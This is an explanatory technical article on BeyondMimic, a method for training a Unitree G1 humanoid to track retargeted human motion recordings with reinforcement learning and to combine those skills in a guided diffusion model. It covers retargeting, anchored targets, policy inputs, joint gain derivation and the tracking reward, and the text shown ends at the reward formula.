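# BeyondMimic: how a humanoid robot learns skills from human motion and combines them for new tasks

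## What BeyondMimic is and the ideas it builds on

BeyondMimic is a method for training humanoid robots to move with the agility and style of people. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and Stanford University developed it and tested it on the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid about 1.3 metres tall. The robot first learns to reproduce movements from recordings of people walking, running, dancing, doing martial arts and turning cartwheels. A second round of training combines these skills into one model, which a user can direct to do tasks it wasn't trained on, such as walking to a chosen spot, following a joystick or avoiding an obstacle. For each new task, the user supplies a short formula that scores how well a movement serves the goal, and the model needs no retraining.

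Qiayuan Liao, Takara Truong and Xiaoyu Huang share first authorship of BeyondMimic and settled the order of their names by coin toss. The preprint, Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), *BeyondMimic*, went online on August 11, 2025. Its first version lists Liao, Huang and Koushil Sreenath at Berkeley, and Truong, Guy Tevet and C. Karen Liu at Stanford. Sreenath and Liu supervised the project jointly. The fourth version, posted on November 13, 2025, added a seventh author, Yuman Gao. The peer-reviewed paper, Liao, Truong and colleagues (2026), *BeyondMimic*, appeared in *Science Robotics* on August 26, 2026, according to the research index Frontier.

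The versions differ in substance, so a figure from one may not hold for another. In the August 2025 version, the team showed jumping spins, sprints and cartwheels. They steered the robot with a diffusion model (a model that generates data by removing noise in small steps) that worked directly on the robot's movements and motor commands. The November revision introduced a "latent" diffusion model, which handles the commands in a compressed form. It also added aerial cartwheels, spin-kicks and flip-kicks, as well as a new task called motion inpainting, in which the user specifies a few poses and the model fills in the movement between them. The journal paper keeps the latent model.

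### The Unitree G1

Unitree is a robotics company in Hangzhou, China. Its chief executive, Wang Xingxing, founded it in 2016 and led its move from robot dogs to humanoids (Campbell, 2026). *The Robots Cometh*, Campbell's profile for *Time*, calls the G1 the company's flagship.

According to Unitree's specifications, the G1 is 1.32 metres tall and weighs about 35 kilograms with its battery, which lasts around two hours. The basic model costs 13,500 US dollars before tax and shipping. It has 23 motorised joints, with six in each leg, five in each arm and one in the waist. A "joint" here means a single axis of rotation, which engineers call a degree of freedom, so a hip counts as three because it can swing forward, swing sideways and twist. Only the EDU version lets customers program the robot themselves, and it has 23 to 43 joints depending on the options. Adding two joints at the waist and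 two at each wrist brings the total to 29, and adding a three-fingered hand with seven joints to each arm brings it to 43. The strongest motors, at the knees, produce up to 90 newton-metres of torque, or 120 in the EDU version.

The G1 senses its surroundings with a depth camera (an Intel RealSense D435i) and a LiDAR (a Livox MID-360), which measures distances with laser light (Kang Wei, 2025, *G1*). Balance and agility depend more on sensors that measure the robot's own body. Encoders in the joints report their angles, and an inertial measurement unit, a package of gyroscopes and accelerometers, reports how the body tilts and turns. NVIDIA's *G1 Whole-Body Tracker*, a separate software package for the same robot, relies on joint positions and velocities, the orientation of the torso, and the rotation speed of the pelvis. BeyondMimic's motion-tracking controller also takes no camera images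 as input. Joint angles and tilt do not directly give the robot's position in a room or its speed across the floor, so other software or outside cameras must supply estimates of both.

### Policies, reinforcement learning and simulation

The program that moves the robot is a *policy*, a neural network that turns what the robot senses into motor commands many times a second. Before training, its commands are useless. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network until the commands have the desired effect.

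BeyondMimic trains its motion-tracking policies by *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error. The standard mathematical frame is the Markov decision process. At each time step $t$ the robot is in some state, the policy $\pi$ chooses an action, physics determines the next state, and a formula written by the researchers assigns a number, the reward $r_t$. Training searches for the policy that maximises the expected total

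$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r_t\right],$$

where $T$ is the length of the attempt and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes early rewards count for a little more than late ones. No teacher marks the correct command at each instant. The policy tries variations, and the training procedure makes those that led to more reward more likely next time. Since reward is the only guide, everything the researchers care about has to enter the formula somehow. In BeyondMimic's case, as the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *跨校研究推 AI 框架 人形機器人學會高擬真人類動作* (2026), the robot earns reward for copying a recorded movement accurately and for avoiding twitches, needless collisions and dangerous joint positions.

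A policy may fall many thousands of times before it can do a cartwheel, and that many falls would destroy a real robot. Researchers therefore train policies in *simulation*, where a program computes how a virtual copy of the robot responds to gravity, contact and motor torque. Many simulated robots can also practise in parallel. Experiential Technologies' *G1 Moves* (2026), a collection of dance, martial-arts and acrobatic clips for the 29-joint G1, includes policies trained in 8,192 simulated environments at once.

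Moving a policy from simulation to a physical machine, known as *sim-to-real transfer*, is the hard part. Liao and colleagues explain in the August 2025 text that success in simulation carries over poorly because a simulated character can have idealised physics, motors of unlimited strength and perfect knowledge of its own state. A real humanoid is limited in all three respects, and a small error in the middle of a jump can make it fall.

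The recordings come from *motion capture*, which measures the positions of a person's body over time. Studios traditionally put markers on a performer surrounded by cameras, but *G1 Moves* used a markerless system and, for some clips, ordinary video from a single camera. Because a person and a G1 differ in proportions and joints, software then converts the recording into joint angles and positions that fit the robot. This step is called *retargeting*, and its result is a *reference motion*.

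A reference motion gives the position and velocity of every joint at every moment, but not the forces needed to produce the movement. It does not specify how hard the knee motor must push at take-off, or how to recover when a foot lands two centimetres off. A robot that only drove its joints through the recorded angles would soon lose its balance. *Motion tracking* is the problem of finding commands that produce the movement on a body with weight and limited strength, and a policy trained to do this is called a tracking policy.

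### From hand-written goals to imitation

A survey by Gu, Shi, Sreenath and colleagues traces humanoid locomotion from controllers built on explicit physical models, through reinforcement learning in large-scale simulation, to generative models that produce whole-body behaviour. The early methods made robots walk, but the robots did not move like people. 网易's *Science Robotics：机器人会空翻并不稀奇，伯克利、斯坦福团队搞定了“什么时候该空翻”* (2026), a Chinese press account of the journal paper, lists constant stepping, bent knees and heavy landings as typical symptoms. It attributes them to simplified physical models, layered planners and rewards written for a single task.

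Reinforcement learning extended the range of behaviour to stairs, running and rough ground, but researchers still had to write the reward. When the goal is walking, a reward for forward speed alone may produce a shuffle or a series of lunges. The designer therefore adds terms for lifting the feet, keeping the torso upright and not wasting energy, then adjusts their weights until the result looks acceptable. Little of that work helps when the next behaviour is a kick. Liao and colleagues write that task-specific controllers for legged robots can produce robust locomotion, but that each task demands extensive reward engineering, the movement lacks naturalness, and the approach does not scale to the range of skills a general-purpose robot would need.

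DeepMimic, a method from 2018, replaced most of this hand-written detail with a recorded human movement. The policy earns more reward the more closely its body follows the recording at each moment. The same reward formula can therefore be used for a walk and a spin-kick, because only the recording differs. The policy also learns the performer's style, such as how they swing their arms, because matching it earns more reward. Since the policy controls a body in a physical simulation, the resulting movement is one that body can perform under gravity, which is not always true of a movement drawn by an animator.

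DeepMimic controlled simulated characters. Later work in computer animation built controllers that used learned human movements to solve new tasks, still in simulation. Robotics researchers adopted the reward idea, but they also had to deal with real motors and floors, which simulated characters avoid.

### The state of the art in mid-2025

The fullest account of where this had led by the summer of 2025 is in the August preprint by Liao and colleagues. The judgements of quality below are theirs, and they were presenting a competitor to the systems they describe. The account is also dated, since later trackers, including *SuperMimic* (2026), have advanced the field.

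The first robots trained using DeepMimic's approach learned from a few similar motion recordings. Training rewarded them both for imitating the recordings and for completing one task. Four-legged robots learned to walk or play goalkeeper, and two-legged robots learned to jump and run, but each could do only one task in one style.

Researchers then trained humanoids to perform harder movements, one at a time. ASAP, from Carnegie Mellon University and NVIDIA, addressed the mismatch between simulation and reality. Its developers ran the robot, recorded how it behaved, and trained an additional model that corrects the actions inside the simulator, so that the simulated robot responds more like the real one. Such data are noisy and scarce, as co-lead researcher Wenli Xiao explained in the CMU Robotics Institute's *New Framework From CMU, NVIDIA Enables Stiff Humanoids To Move With Agility*. The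 robot jumped, kicked and squatted. Liao and colleagues object that every motion needs its own correction model, which tends to fit that one short clip and little else.

KungfuBot and HuB also achieved high-quality motion on real robots. Their developers relied on domain randomization, which varies physical properties such as friction during training so that the policy tolerates errors in the simulation. They carefully chose the variations by hand, again for single short motions, so teaching a robot a hundred movements would mean repeating this work a hundred times.

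Other groups wanted one policy that could follow many motions. PHC had shown that this was possible in animation, and OmniH2O, Exbody and HumanPlus applied the idea to physical humanoids, though with markedly lower quality than in animation. TWIST, from Stanford and Simon Fraser University, let a person in a motion-capture system control a humanoid live, for instance to make it box, as heise online describes in *Humanoid robots*. Liao and colleagues say that TWIST tracks motions well, but mainly static ones. They assess CLONE and UniTracker similarly, describing responsive upper bodies but fairly gentle walking.

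GMT tracked some dynamic motions but had other drawbacks. Its policy follows the reference's speed but not its path through the room, so small errors add up and the robot can finish a sequence far from where the performer did. GMT also depends on an extra reward for regular stepping, which is a partial return to hand-written goals. Liao and colleagues considered the work of Grandia and colleagues the best multi-motion tracking up to then, but it was done on a small robot and without dynamic motions.

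The press account in 网易 offers an explanation for this pattern. A single policy for many skills scales well, but reinforcement learning may explore too little of what each skill requires, which makes the movements unnatural. Separate policies produce more natural movements, but each needs its own tuning. Liao and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet shown multi-motion tracking on a real humanoid with both high quality and highly dynamic skills. Their own aim was a little narrower. They wanted to track recordings several minutes long, each containing many different movements, with the same reward and settings every time. This yields a collection of tracking policies that still have to be combined.

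Even a good tracking policy needs a reference motion to follow. It can perform a recorded run, but a user who wants the robot to run to the door has no recording of that. Adding a reward for reaching the door would require training the policy again. NVIDIA's *Unified Whole-Body Control for Physically Simulated Humanoids* names two prominent methods of the time, Adversarial Motion Priors and Human2Humanoid, that also need a newly trained controller for any change in how the humanoid is controlled. Liao and colleagues argued that the field lacked a way to merge learned movements into one policy on physical humanoids and direct it afterwards.

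### BeyondMimic in two stages

BeyondMimic works in two stages, tracking and then steering. The first stage uses reinforcement learning in simulation to train policies that track recorded human motions, with the same rewards and training settings for every motion. Later versions of the work use about two and a half hours of recordings. The second stage is *distillation*, in which one model, here a diffusion model, is trained to reproduce the behaviour of several already trained policies. The model generates the robot's next movements together with the commands that produce them. Because it predicts where the body will go, a user can score the prediction with a cost function, a formula whose value rises as the movement departs from the goal. At each noise-removal step, the method shifts the prediction in the direction that lowers the cost, a technique called classifier guidance. With a joystick,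 for example, the cost is the difference between the predicted velocity and the velocity the user asks for, and the robot can speed up from a walk to a run as the user pushes the stick forward.

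## Turning recorded human motion into targets for the robot

BeyondMimic's first stage starts from recordings of people, most of them from LAFAN1, a motion-capture collection that Harvey and colleagues published in 2020 for computer animation research. The original collection contains 77 sequences from five performers, according to *DynaMimic* (2026), a later paper on humanoid motion tracking. Unitree adapted LAFAN1 to the bodies of its own humanoids, and Liao and colleagues used the adapted set as their main data for the August 2025 version of BeyondMimic.

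Unitree's set has 40 recordings, in categories such as walking, running, jumping, dancing, fighting, and falling and getting up. Each lasts about 3 minutes, for a total of roughly two hours. BeyondMimic's later versions use about two and a half hours. One recording can contain many movements that vary widely in difficulty, such as a dance that includes a cartwheel.

For the August tracking tests, the team drew 25 of the 40 recordings at random, with at least one from each category. They added four short clips from earlier systems: Cristiano Ronaldo's goal celebration from ASAP, a side kick from KungfuBot and two balance exercises from HuB. In that version, the second stage used narrower data, a selection of walking motions from LAFAN1 and AMASS, another motion-capture archive.

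### Fitting a human movement to the robot

Most retargeting software first pairs points on the person, such as hands, feet and torso, with points on the robot. It shrinks the human positions to the robot's size, then uses inverse kinematics to search for the joint angles that bring the robot's points as close as possible to those positions.

Shrinking the motion to the robot's size causes problems when the person is touching something. In the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society interview *Lujie Yang on Teaching Humanoid Robots by Preserving Interactions*, Yang gives the example of someone holding a box. If the performer is 1.8 metres tall, the software scales distances to about 72% to fit the G1. Hands that held a 40-centimetre box end up 29 centimetres apart, each more than 5 centimetres inside the box.

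Feet slide for a related reason. Robots don't have human proportions, so the software may need one scale for the path of the pelvis and another for the legs. Suppose these are 75% and 65%, and the person's pelvis travels 40 centimetres forward over a planted foot. The robot's pelvis should then travel 30 centimetres, but its foot moves back only 26 centimetres relative to the pelvis, so the foot slides 4 centimetres along the floor. Limbs can also pass through each other or through the ground, because the paired points have no thickness and the basic search has no rule against such collisions.

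Unitree keeps its retargeting software private, but Robotics 24/7's *Unitree Robotics teaches humanoids to dance with motion capture data* (2025) outlines how it works. The software respects limits on joint angles and speeds but does not account for forces or motor strength. A converted movement may therefore fit the robot's shape but require more than its motors can deliver.

In *Retargeting Matters*, Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025) measured how much such flaws affect BeyondMimic. They converted 21 LAFAN1 sequences, from 5 seconds to about 2 minutes long, with PHC, ProtoMotions and their own method, GMR, and also included Unitree's conversion. They then trained a separate BeyondMimic policy on each converted sequence, without adjusting the rewards, and tested the policies in simulation. For 14 of the 21 sequences, the policies worked almost perfectly with every conversion.

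The failures had visible causes in the converted motions. In two long dances, PHC's conversion put the robot below the floor, by 60 centimetres in one case, and the two policies failed almost every attempt. ProtoMotions let the legs intersect during a stop-and-go run, and the policy completed 26 of 100 attempts in a second simulator set up to mimic real deployment. GMR produced sudden jumps at the waist in another dance, and the policy completed 51 of 100 attempts. With Unitree's conversion, the policies completed all four sequences every time in the same simulator.

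The choice of first frame also mattered, because a robot that starts in its default standing pose must be able to reach the first recorded pose safely. Even with Unitree's data, one turning movement succeeded in only 47% of attempts when it started from the original first frame, but in every attempt when it started from a slightly later one.

C. Karen Liu supervised both this study and BeyondMimic, though the two teams developed their methods independently. The study left out crawling and getting up from the floor, which involve more complicated contacts. Even so, its results narrow the claim that BeyondMimic needs no tuning for individual motions. The claim holds for recordings that have been converted well, and Unitree had already done the conversion.

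### How OmniRetarget preserves contacts

A month after BeyondMimic's first preprint, *OmniRetarget* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presented a way to remove these flaws during retargeting. Xiaoyu Huang and C. Karen Liu worked on both papers. According to IEEE RAS, OmniRetarget won the prizes for best paper overall and best paper in manipulation and locomotion at the 2026 International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA).

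OmniRetarget connects points on the body, nearby objects and the terrain into a three-dimensional network, called an interaction mesh. Unitree's software also uses such a mesh. For each point $p_i$, OmniRetarget computes the offset from the average position of its neighbours $N(i)$:

$$L(p_i) = p_i - \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)} p_j.$$

For a hand on a box, the neighbours include points on the box, so $L$ captures where the hand lies relative to the surface it touches. At each frame $t$, the software looks for the robot pose $q_t$ that changes these offsets least:

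$$\min_{q_t}\;\sum_i \left\|L(p_i^{\text{human}})-L\big(p_i^{\text{robot}}(q_t)\big)\right\|^2+\left\|q_t-q_{t-1}\right\|_Q^2.$$

The second term, with weights $Q$, penalises jumps between consecutive frames. The search must also satisfy hard constraints: bodies may not overlap, joints must stay within their angle and speed limits, and a planted foot must stay where it was in the previous frame. A foot counts as planted when its horizontal speed in the recording falls below 1 centimetre per second. Some earlier methods only penalised collisions, so their results could include a collision if it allowed a closer match elsewhere.

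On LAFAN1, Yang and colleagues found that Unitree's conversion let bodies penetrate each other or the floor 9% of the time, by up to about 3 centimetres, and let planted feet slide 6% of the time. OmniRetarget eliminated the sliding and limited penetration to about 1 centimetre, which remained because of approximations in its solver. Policies trained on either version succeeded in every simulated test, so the cleaner data did not raise the success rate for movements on an empty floor, the kind BeyondMimic tracks.

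OmniRetarget's advantage appeared when the robot had to handle objects or climb. Using BeyondMimic's training settings, the team reached 82% success at moving boxes with OmniRetarget's data, against 71% with PHC's and 51% with GMR's. On climbing tasks, success was 95% with OmniRetarget's data, 53% with PHC's and 79% with GMR's. The team ran the rival methods itself, starting from their default settings, so experts in those methods might have got better results.

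OmniRetarget treats the recording as correct, so if motion-capture software puts a hand on the wrong side of an object, the robot's version will contain the same error. *ReActor* (2026) runs a physics simulation during the conversion. In its comparisons, the output of GMR and OmniRetarget contained faulty ground contacts, and policies trained on ReActor's data followed the movements more closely.

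### Why absolute positions make bad targets

For each frame, a retargeted file gives the position and orientation of the robot's pelvis and the angle of every joint. A script in HybridRobotics' *BeyondMimic Motion Tracking Code*, the released training software, works outward from the pelvis through the joints. It computes the position, orientation and velocity of every *body*, meaning a rigid part such as a shin or forearm.

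The resulting positions are fixed points in a room, but the robot won't stay on the performer's path, because random pushes during training and differences between the simulator and the real world move it off course. If it drifts 40 centimetres to the left, each hand and foot will be 40 centimetres from its recorded position, even if the robot is dancing perfectly. If the policy aimed for those positions, the robot would have to lunge sideways mid-step, which would spoil the movement and might cause a fall.

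BeyondMimic chooses one body, usually the torso or pelvis, as the *anchor*. The anchor's target is its recorded position and orientation in the room, so the policy is still trained to return to the recorded path, which GMT ignores altogether. BeyondMimic places the targets for all the other bodies around the anchor's actual position.

Only drift in horizontal position and heading is harmless enough to ignore in this way. On a flat floor, a cartwheel works equally well a metre to the left or facing another wall. Height and tilt matter because gravity acts vertically. A jump that stays 10 centimetres lower is a smaller jump, and a body leaning 20 degrees too far forward may be about to fall. *Stubborn* (2026), a later framework for motion tracking and fall recovery, likewise removes horizontal drift and heading when it compares body positions, but keeps forward and sideways tilt.

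### The anchoring rule

BeyondMimic keeps the recorded height, moves the motion horizontally to the robot, and turns it by the difference in heading. Let $p$ stand for a position and $R$ for an orientation. The subscript $a$ marks the anchor, $b$ another body, and $m$ a value from the reference motion. The targets, written with a hat, are

$$\hat p_b = p_\Delta + R_\Delta\,(p_{b,m}-p_{a,m}), \qquad \hat R_b = R_\Delta R_{b,m},$$

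$$p_\Delta=(p_{a,x},\;p_{a,y},\;p_{a,m,z}), \qquad R_\Delta=R_z\!\left(\mathrm{yaw}\!\left(R_a R_{a,m}^{-1}\right)\right).$$

The vector $p_\Delta$ combines the robot's horizontal position with the anchor's height in the recording. The product $R_a R_{a,m}^{-1}$ rotates the recorded anchor orientation to the robot's actual one. The function yaw extracts the part of this rotation about the vertical axis, and $R_z$ applies only that part. This works even in a cartwheel, where an upside-down torso has no clear heading, because the rotation between two torsos with nearly the same orientation is still well defined.

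As an example, let $x$ point forward, $y$ left and $z$ up, with distances in metres. The reference torso is upright at (2.0, 0, 0.8), facing forward, with one hand at (2.3, 0.2, 1.0). The robot's torso is at (1.6, 0.3, 0.75) and has turned 90° to the left.

1. Subtracting the reference torso from the reference hand gives the offset (0.3, 0.2, 0.2). The hand is 30 centimetres in front of the torso, 20 to its left and 20 above it.
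2. A quarter turn to the left changes the offset to (−0.2, 0.3, 0.2).
3. Adding the robot's horizontal position and the reference height, (1.6, 0.3, 0.8), gives a hand target of (1.4, 0.6, 1.0).

The target is again 30 centimetres in front of the robot and 20 to its left. The original point, (2.3, 0.2, 1.0), would have been 70 centimetres to its right and slightly behind it. The rule keeps the reference height, so the hand target doesn't drop even though the robot has sagged by 5 centimetres. Its hand has to be 25 centimetres above its torso until the torso rises again.

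The rule leaves velocities unchanged. If the recorded hand moves forward along $x$, its target velocity still points along $x$ after the robot has turned left, even though $x$ now points towards the robot's right. This mismatch hardly matters when the heading error is small, but the position and velocity targets conflict when it is large.

In the August 2025 text, Liao and colleagues print the rule in a more compact form:

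$$\hat T_b=T_\Delta\,T_{a,m}^{-1}\,T_{b,m},$$

where each $T$ combines a position and an orientation, and $T_\Delta$ consists of $p_\Delta$ and $R_\Delta$. Read literally, this formula does something else. The factor $T_{a,m}^{-1}$ cancels the anchor's entire recorded orientation, including its tilt, and $R_\Delta$ restores only the difference in heading.

Suppose that in a recorded bow the torso leans forward by 30° with the feet 80 centimetres straight below it, and the robot is in exactly the same pose. The targets should then match the recording. The printed formula would rotate the whole figure until the torso was upright, moving the foot targets 40 centimetres forward and 11 centimetres off the floor. It would also lose the recorded heading. The problem doesn't appear in the hand example because the reference torso there is upright and faces along $x$.

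The working implementation appears to follow the first version of the rule. *MimicX* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on BeyondMimic's tracking method in mjlab, a simulation library that Qiayuan Liao helped write. HybridRobotics links from the original code to a reproduction in mjlab. The equation in *MimicX* rotates the recorded offsets by the heading difference alone and leaves their tilt intact. *PHUMA* (2025), a motion dataset paper that uses BeyondMimic's rewards, also says that the relative targets leave out horizontal position and heading. The extra inverse rotation is therefore probably an error in the printed notation.

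### Tracking only some of the bodies

A G1 with 29 joints has 30 connected bodies, many of them very close together. For instance, each hip has three motors with short links between them. Once the pelvis and thigh are in the right place, separate targets for the parts between them add little. They would also distort training, because the reward averages the errors over all tracked bodies, so tracking three neighbouring hip parts would count the hip three times.

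BeyondMimic sets targets for selected bodies on the robot. Unitree's training software has a very similar tracking task, and *モーショントラッキング設定(tracking_env_cfg.py)*, a Japanese guide to it, lists 14 bodies: the pelvis, the torso (the anchor), and one at each hip, knee, ankle, shoulder, elbow and wrist.

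## What the tracking policy senses, commands and is rewarded for

BeyondMimic trains a separate tracking policy for each recording, but all the policies have the same inputs, type of output and reward. Liao and colleagues describe this design in the August 2025 text.

### What the policy receives

At every control step, the policy receives one list of numbers describing the robot at that moment. For a G1 with 29 joints, the list has 160 entries.

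| Input | Entries |
|---|---|
| Joint angles and speeds in the current frame of the reference motion | 58 |
| The anchor's error in position (3) and orientation (6) | 9 |
| The pelvis's velocity (3) and rotation speed (3) | 6 |
| The robot's actual joint angles and speeds | 58 |
| The policy's previous command | 29 |

The reference joint angles and speeds only mark the current moment in the recording. Liao and colleagues don't intend the policy to copy them directly, and nothing in the reward compares the robot's joint angles with the recorded ones. The speeds matter because a knee passes through 40 degrees both while bending and while straightening, and the angle alone can't distinguish the two moments.

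Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026), in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, removed the reference joint speeds from the inputs of a single G1 policy that tracks thousands of motions. Errors in the pelvis's position and orientation rose by 7 to 14% in simulation, and joint-angle errors by 8%.

The policy's inputs include no later frames of the recording, so during training it has to learn which combination of angles and speeds comes before a jump. This is feasible for a policy trained on only one recording, though two nearly identical moments that lead to different movements could still cause errors.

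BeyondMimic describes the anchor's orientation error with the first two columns of a rotation matrix, six numbers that change smoothly with orientation. Three angles would be enough, but an angle jumps from 180 to −180 degrees at a half turn, so two almost identical orientations could produce very different inputs. The orientation error also helps with balance. The policy's inputs don't include the direction of gravity, but it can infer the robot's tilt from the recorded pose and the robot's deviation from that pose.

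Software has to estimate the robot's position and its speed across the floor. When those estimates are unreliable, or drift doesn't matter, Liao and colleagues leave out the three position errors and the three components of the pelvis's velocity, which shortens the list to 154 entries.

### Why there is no history

Many controllers for legged robots also receive measurements from several past time steps. BeyondMimic's tracking policies don't, and Liao and colleagues give no explicit reason, but the other inputs make a history less necessary. In an ideal simulation, the robot's present positions and velocities, together with the forces on it, determine what happens next. Past measurements help when some of that information is missing. For example, a network could estimate the robot's speed from a series of joint angles and tilts, but BeyondMimic supplies an estimate directly. The previous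 command, with a joint's angle and speed, also indicates how hard the motor is pushing.

History helped the policy in Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's study. Removing the previous ten time steps from its input raised errors in the pelvis's position and orientation by 38 to 50% and joint-angle errors by 10%, although the robot still completed all 1,024 test motions without falling. The history may have compensated for missing inputs, since the policy received neither the robot's speed across the floor nor its position error. The policy also had to follow many different motions. Liao and colleagues didn't test whether history would help BeyondMimic less when the policy has good estimates, or more when it runs on the shorter list of inputs, but both are possible.

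### The critic's extra information

During training, a second network works alongside the policy. This network, the *critic*, predicts how much reward the robot will collect from its present state onward. Without such a prediction, a reward of 3 would be hard to interpret, since it could be excellent in the middle of a spin and poor in a slow walk. The training procedure therefore compares the outcome of an action with the critic's prediction:

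$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the critic's prediction for state $s$, and $A_t$ measures how much better the action turned out than expected. Suppose the critic predicts 300, the robot receives a reward of 3, and the critic predicts 302 from the next state. With $\gamma=0.99$, $A_t$ is about 2, so training makes the action more likely. The HybridRobotics code uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which combines such comparisons over many steps and limits how far one update can change the policy.

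The critic never runs on the robot, so it can use information that only the simulator has. Researchers call this arrangement an *asymmetric actor-critic*, where "actor" is another word for the policy. BeyondMimic's critic receives everything the policy receives, plus the position and orientation of every body relative to the anchor.

In principle, the joint angles and limb lengths already determine those positions. But the reward depends on where the hands and feet are, so a critic with only joint angles would first have to learn the robot's geometry. With the body positions as inputs, it can estimate the tracking errors directly. Liao and colleagues did this to make training more efficient, but they don't report how much it helped. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman give their critic more inputs, including noise-free measurements, foot contacts and floor friction.

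### From a command to a motor torque

The policy outputs one number $a_j$ for each joint $j$. The software converts it into a *setpoint*, an angle towards which the motor will pull the joint:

$$q_j^{\text{set}}=\bar q_j+\alpha_j a_j.$$

The angle $\bar q_j$ belongs to a fixed default pose, and $\alpha_j$ is the action scale. A simple controller then calculates the torque from the joint's actual angle $q_j$ and speed $\dot q_j$:

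$$\tau_j=k_{p,j}\,(q_j^{\text{set}}-q_j)-k_{d,j}\,\dot q_j.$$

The first term acts like a spring stretched between the joint and its setpoint, with stiffness $k_p$. The second term resists the joint's movement in proportion to its speed, like the damper in a car's suspension.

Choosing $k_p$ and $k_d$ by hand for 29 joints would take a lot of trial and error, so BeyondMimic calculates them from the properties of each motor. With a fixed setpoint and no outside forces, a joint with inertia $I$ obeys

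$$I\ddot q+k_d\dot q+k_p(q-q^{\text{set}})=0.$$

*Tutorial 3*, a lesson on actuator modelling from Menlo's online forum, derives two standard quantities from this equation. The natural frequency, $\omega=\sqrt{k_p/I}$, is the rate at which the joint would swing back and forth without damping. The damping ratio, $\zeta=k_d/(2\sqrt{Ik_p})$, determines whether it overshoots. Below 1, the joint swings past the setpoint and oscillates. At 1, it returns as quickly as possible without overshooting, and above 1 it returns more slowly. Solving for the two gains gives

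$$k_p=I\omega^2,\qquad k_d=2I\zeta\omega.$$

BeyondMimic uses a natural frequency of 10 Hz, or 62.8 radians per second, and a damping ratio of 2 for every joint. Liao and colleagues adapted the rule from a 2025 workshop presentation by Raibert and Farshidian.

The inertia $I$ is the motor rotor's inertia as it appears at the joint, which equals the rotor's own inertia times the square of the gear ratio. With a 10:1 gearbox, the rotor spins ten times as fast as the joint and the gearbox multiplies the rotor's resisting torque by ten, so a rotor inertia of 0.0001 kg·m² becomes 0.01 kg·m² at the joint.

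For a joint with that inertia and a maximum torque of 50 newton-metres, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The stiffness is $k_p=0.01\times62.8^2\approx39.5$ newton-metres per radian.
2. The damping is $k_d=2\times0.01\times2\times62.8\approx2.5$ newton-metre-seconds per radian.
3. The action scale is $\alpha=0.25\,\tau_{\max}/k_p=0.25\times50/39.5\approx0.32$ radians, or about 18 degrees.

Amadio and Mingo Hoffman list the values this rule gives for the real robot. The joint that swings the G1's thigh forward and back has a stiffness of 40.2 and a damping of 2.56, very close to the values in the example. Its action scale, 0.55 radians, is larger than the example's because its motor can produce more torque.

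With the factor of 0.25, an output of 1 commands a quarter of the motor's maximum torque when the joint is at rest in the default pose, and an output of 4 commands all of it. Equal outputs therefore use the same fraction of each motor's strength, whether the joint is a strong knee or a weak wrist.

With such a soft spring, the setpoint is often far from where the joint should go. Suppose the example joint is a knee bent by 40 degrees, and holding up the robot takes 35 newton-metres. The spring produces that torque only when the setpoint is 51 degrees from the actual angle, so the policy must command an angle 11 degrees past straight. The knee doesn't move there because the robot's weight pushes back. Liao and colleagues don't restrict setpoints to the joint's range of movement, because the policy uses them to control torque.

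The damping ratio of 2 compensates for leaving the limb's inertia out of the formula, which counts only the rotor's. The real inertia is higher, so the real damping ratio is lower. If the limb raises the total inertia to four times the rotor's share, the damping ratio is actually 1 and the natural frequency falls to 5 Hz. A limb with a mass of five kilograms centred 30 centimetres from the joint adds about 0.45 kg·m², which would lower the damping ratio to about 0.3 and the frequency to 1.5 Hz. Such a joint would swing slowly past its setpoint several times unless the policy kept correcting it.

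### Soft joints and stiff joints

Animation researchers often make joints much stiffer. A stiff joint follows its setpoint almost exactly while the limb moves through the air, so the policy can output roughly the desired angles and let the spring produce the forces. That makes learning easier in a simulator with perfect sensors and very strong motors.

On a real robot, high stiffness magnifies the effect of small errors. If the example joint were ten times stiffer, an error of 0.01 radians in the measured angle would change the torque by 3.9 newton-metres instead of 0.39. If a landing bent the joint 0.1 radians further than planned, the spring would resist with 39 newton-metres instead of 3.9, and more of the shock would reach the gearbox and the body.

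Liao and colleagues also argue that high stiffness makes force harder to infer. In the knee example, the torque produces a 51-degree gap between the setpoint and the joint angle. With the stiffer spring, the gap would be 5 degrees, and measurement noise would obscure it more.

Amadio and Mingo Hoffman compared BeyondMimic's rule with a set of mostly stiffer, hand-chosen values from other tracking systems. In simulation, neither tracked better overall, but the stiffer set raised peak torque by 13%, and by 41% in the upper body. When a real G1 performed the same crouch with each, the stiffer set raised peak torque from 54.5 to 75.2 newton-metres and made the ankles oscillate more, while average torque hardly changed.

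This evidence favours BeyondMimic's settings taken together, but it doesn't isolate the effect of stiffness. The stiffer version also used the same action scale for every joint and had less damping relative to its stiffness. At the hip, its damping ratio was about 1 instead of 2, which could explain part of the extra oscillation. The hardware comparison covered only one crouch in detail.

Low joint stiffness doesn't necessarily make a robot yield when pushed, either. In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) trained one policy with soft joint settings to resist pushes firmly, and another with stiff settings to yield. A policy can react to a push by moving its setpoints, so its training affects the robot's response more than the joint settings do. Reinforcement learning also succeeded across the whole range of settings they tried, provided they tuned the rest of the training to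 match.

The choice of stiffness and damping mattered more when policies ran on real hardware. High stiffness and heavy damping both widened the gap between the simulated and the real motors. The stiffness finding supports BeyondMimic's design. The damping finding doesn't necessarily count against its damping ratio of 2, because that figure applies to the bare motor and the weight of the limbs lowers the actual ratio.

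### The reward

At each step, BeyondMimic compares the tracked bodies with their anchored targets in four ways: position, orientation, velocity and rotation speed. For each, it squares the errors and averages them over the set of target bodies $\mathcal B$:

$$\bar e_\chi=\frac{1}{|\mathcal B|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal B}\|e_{\chi,b}\|^2,\qquad \chi\in\{p,R,v,w\}.$$

The letters stand for position, rotation, velocity and angular velocity. The orientation error is the angle of the turn that would bring the body into its target orientation. An exponential converts each average into a score between 0 and 1, and the reward for tracking is the sum of the four scores:

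$$r_{\text{task}}=\sum_{\chi}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\bar e_\chi}{\sigma_\chi^2}\right).$$

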